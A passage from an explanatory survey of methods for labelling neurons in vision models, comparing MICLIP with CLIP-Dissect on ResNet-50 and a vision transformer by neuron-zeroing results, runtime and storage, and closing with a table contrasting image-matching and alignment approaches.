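On ResNet-50's neurons, the map trained only on images did about as well as CLIP-Dissect, and the full method's advantage came from the predicted class names. In the vision transformer, no method found five neurons that mattered much, but five autoencoder features had a large effect. Information about a class is probably spread over many of the transformer's neurons.

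Shi and colleagues also tested a CLIP model as the classifier, on a texture dataset not used in training. Zeroing the neurons found by the images-only version lowered accuracy by 5.18 points, compared with 0.91 for the full method and 0.65 for CLIP-Dissect. The class names therefore help with the classes they name and seem to hurt with other concepts. They also don't make the map causal, though Shi and colleagues suggest they do, because the predicted class is one more label for each image and the training never intervenes on a neuron. The causal evidence comes from zeroing neurons after training.

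MICLIP and CLIP-Dissect took about the same time on 100,000 images with a vision transformer. MICLIP took 30 minutes to train and 2 minutes to run, and CLIP-Dissect took 30 minutes in total. MICLIP needed much less storage, 94 MB compared with 9.7 GB for CLIP-Dissect.

### Matching and alignment compared

The table compares the two routes in their basic forms and notes where the extensions differ.

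| | Matching through images | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A probe set for neurons, or held-out images with correct labels for errors | Many unlabelled images to fit the map, and a new fit for each model and layer |
| Access to the model | The neuron's activations, or only the predictions when describing errors | All activations of a layer. FaithTrace also needs gradients, and two-way maps need to run the final layer on changed features |
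| Grain | A neuron or a group of errors | A direction, such as a class vector, or a single prediction. Single neurons are possible, but less reliable if they are strongly correlated |
| Cost per new phrase | One pass through the text encoder, then new scores on the stored images | One pass through the text encoder, then one comparison per mapped vector |
| Typical error | Naming something that merely accompanies the neuron's real concept | Naming something that CLIP sees in the image but the classifier doesn't use |
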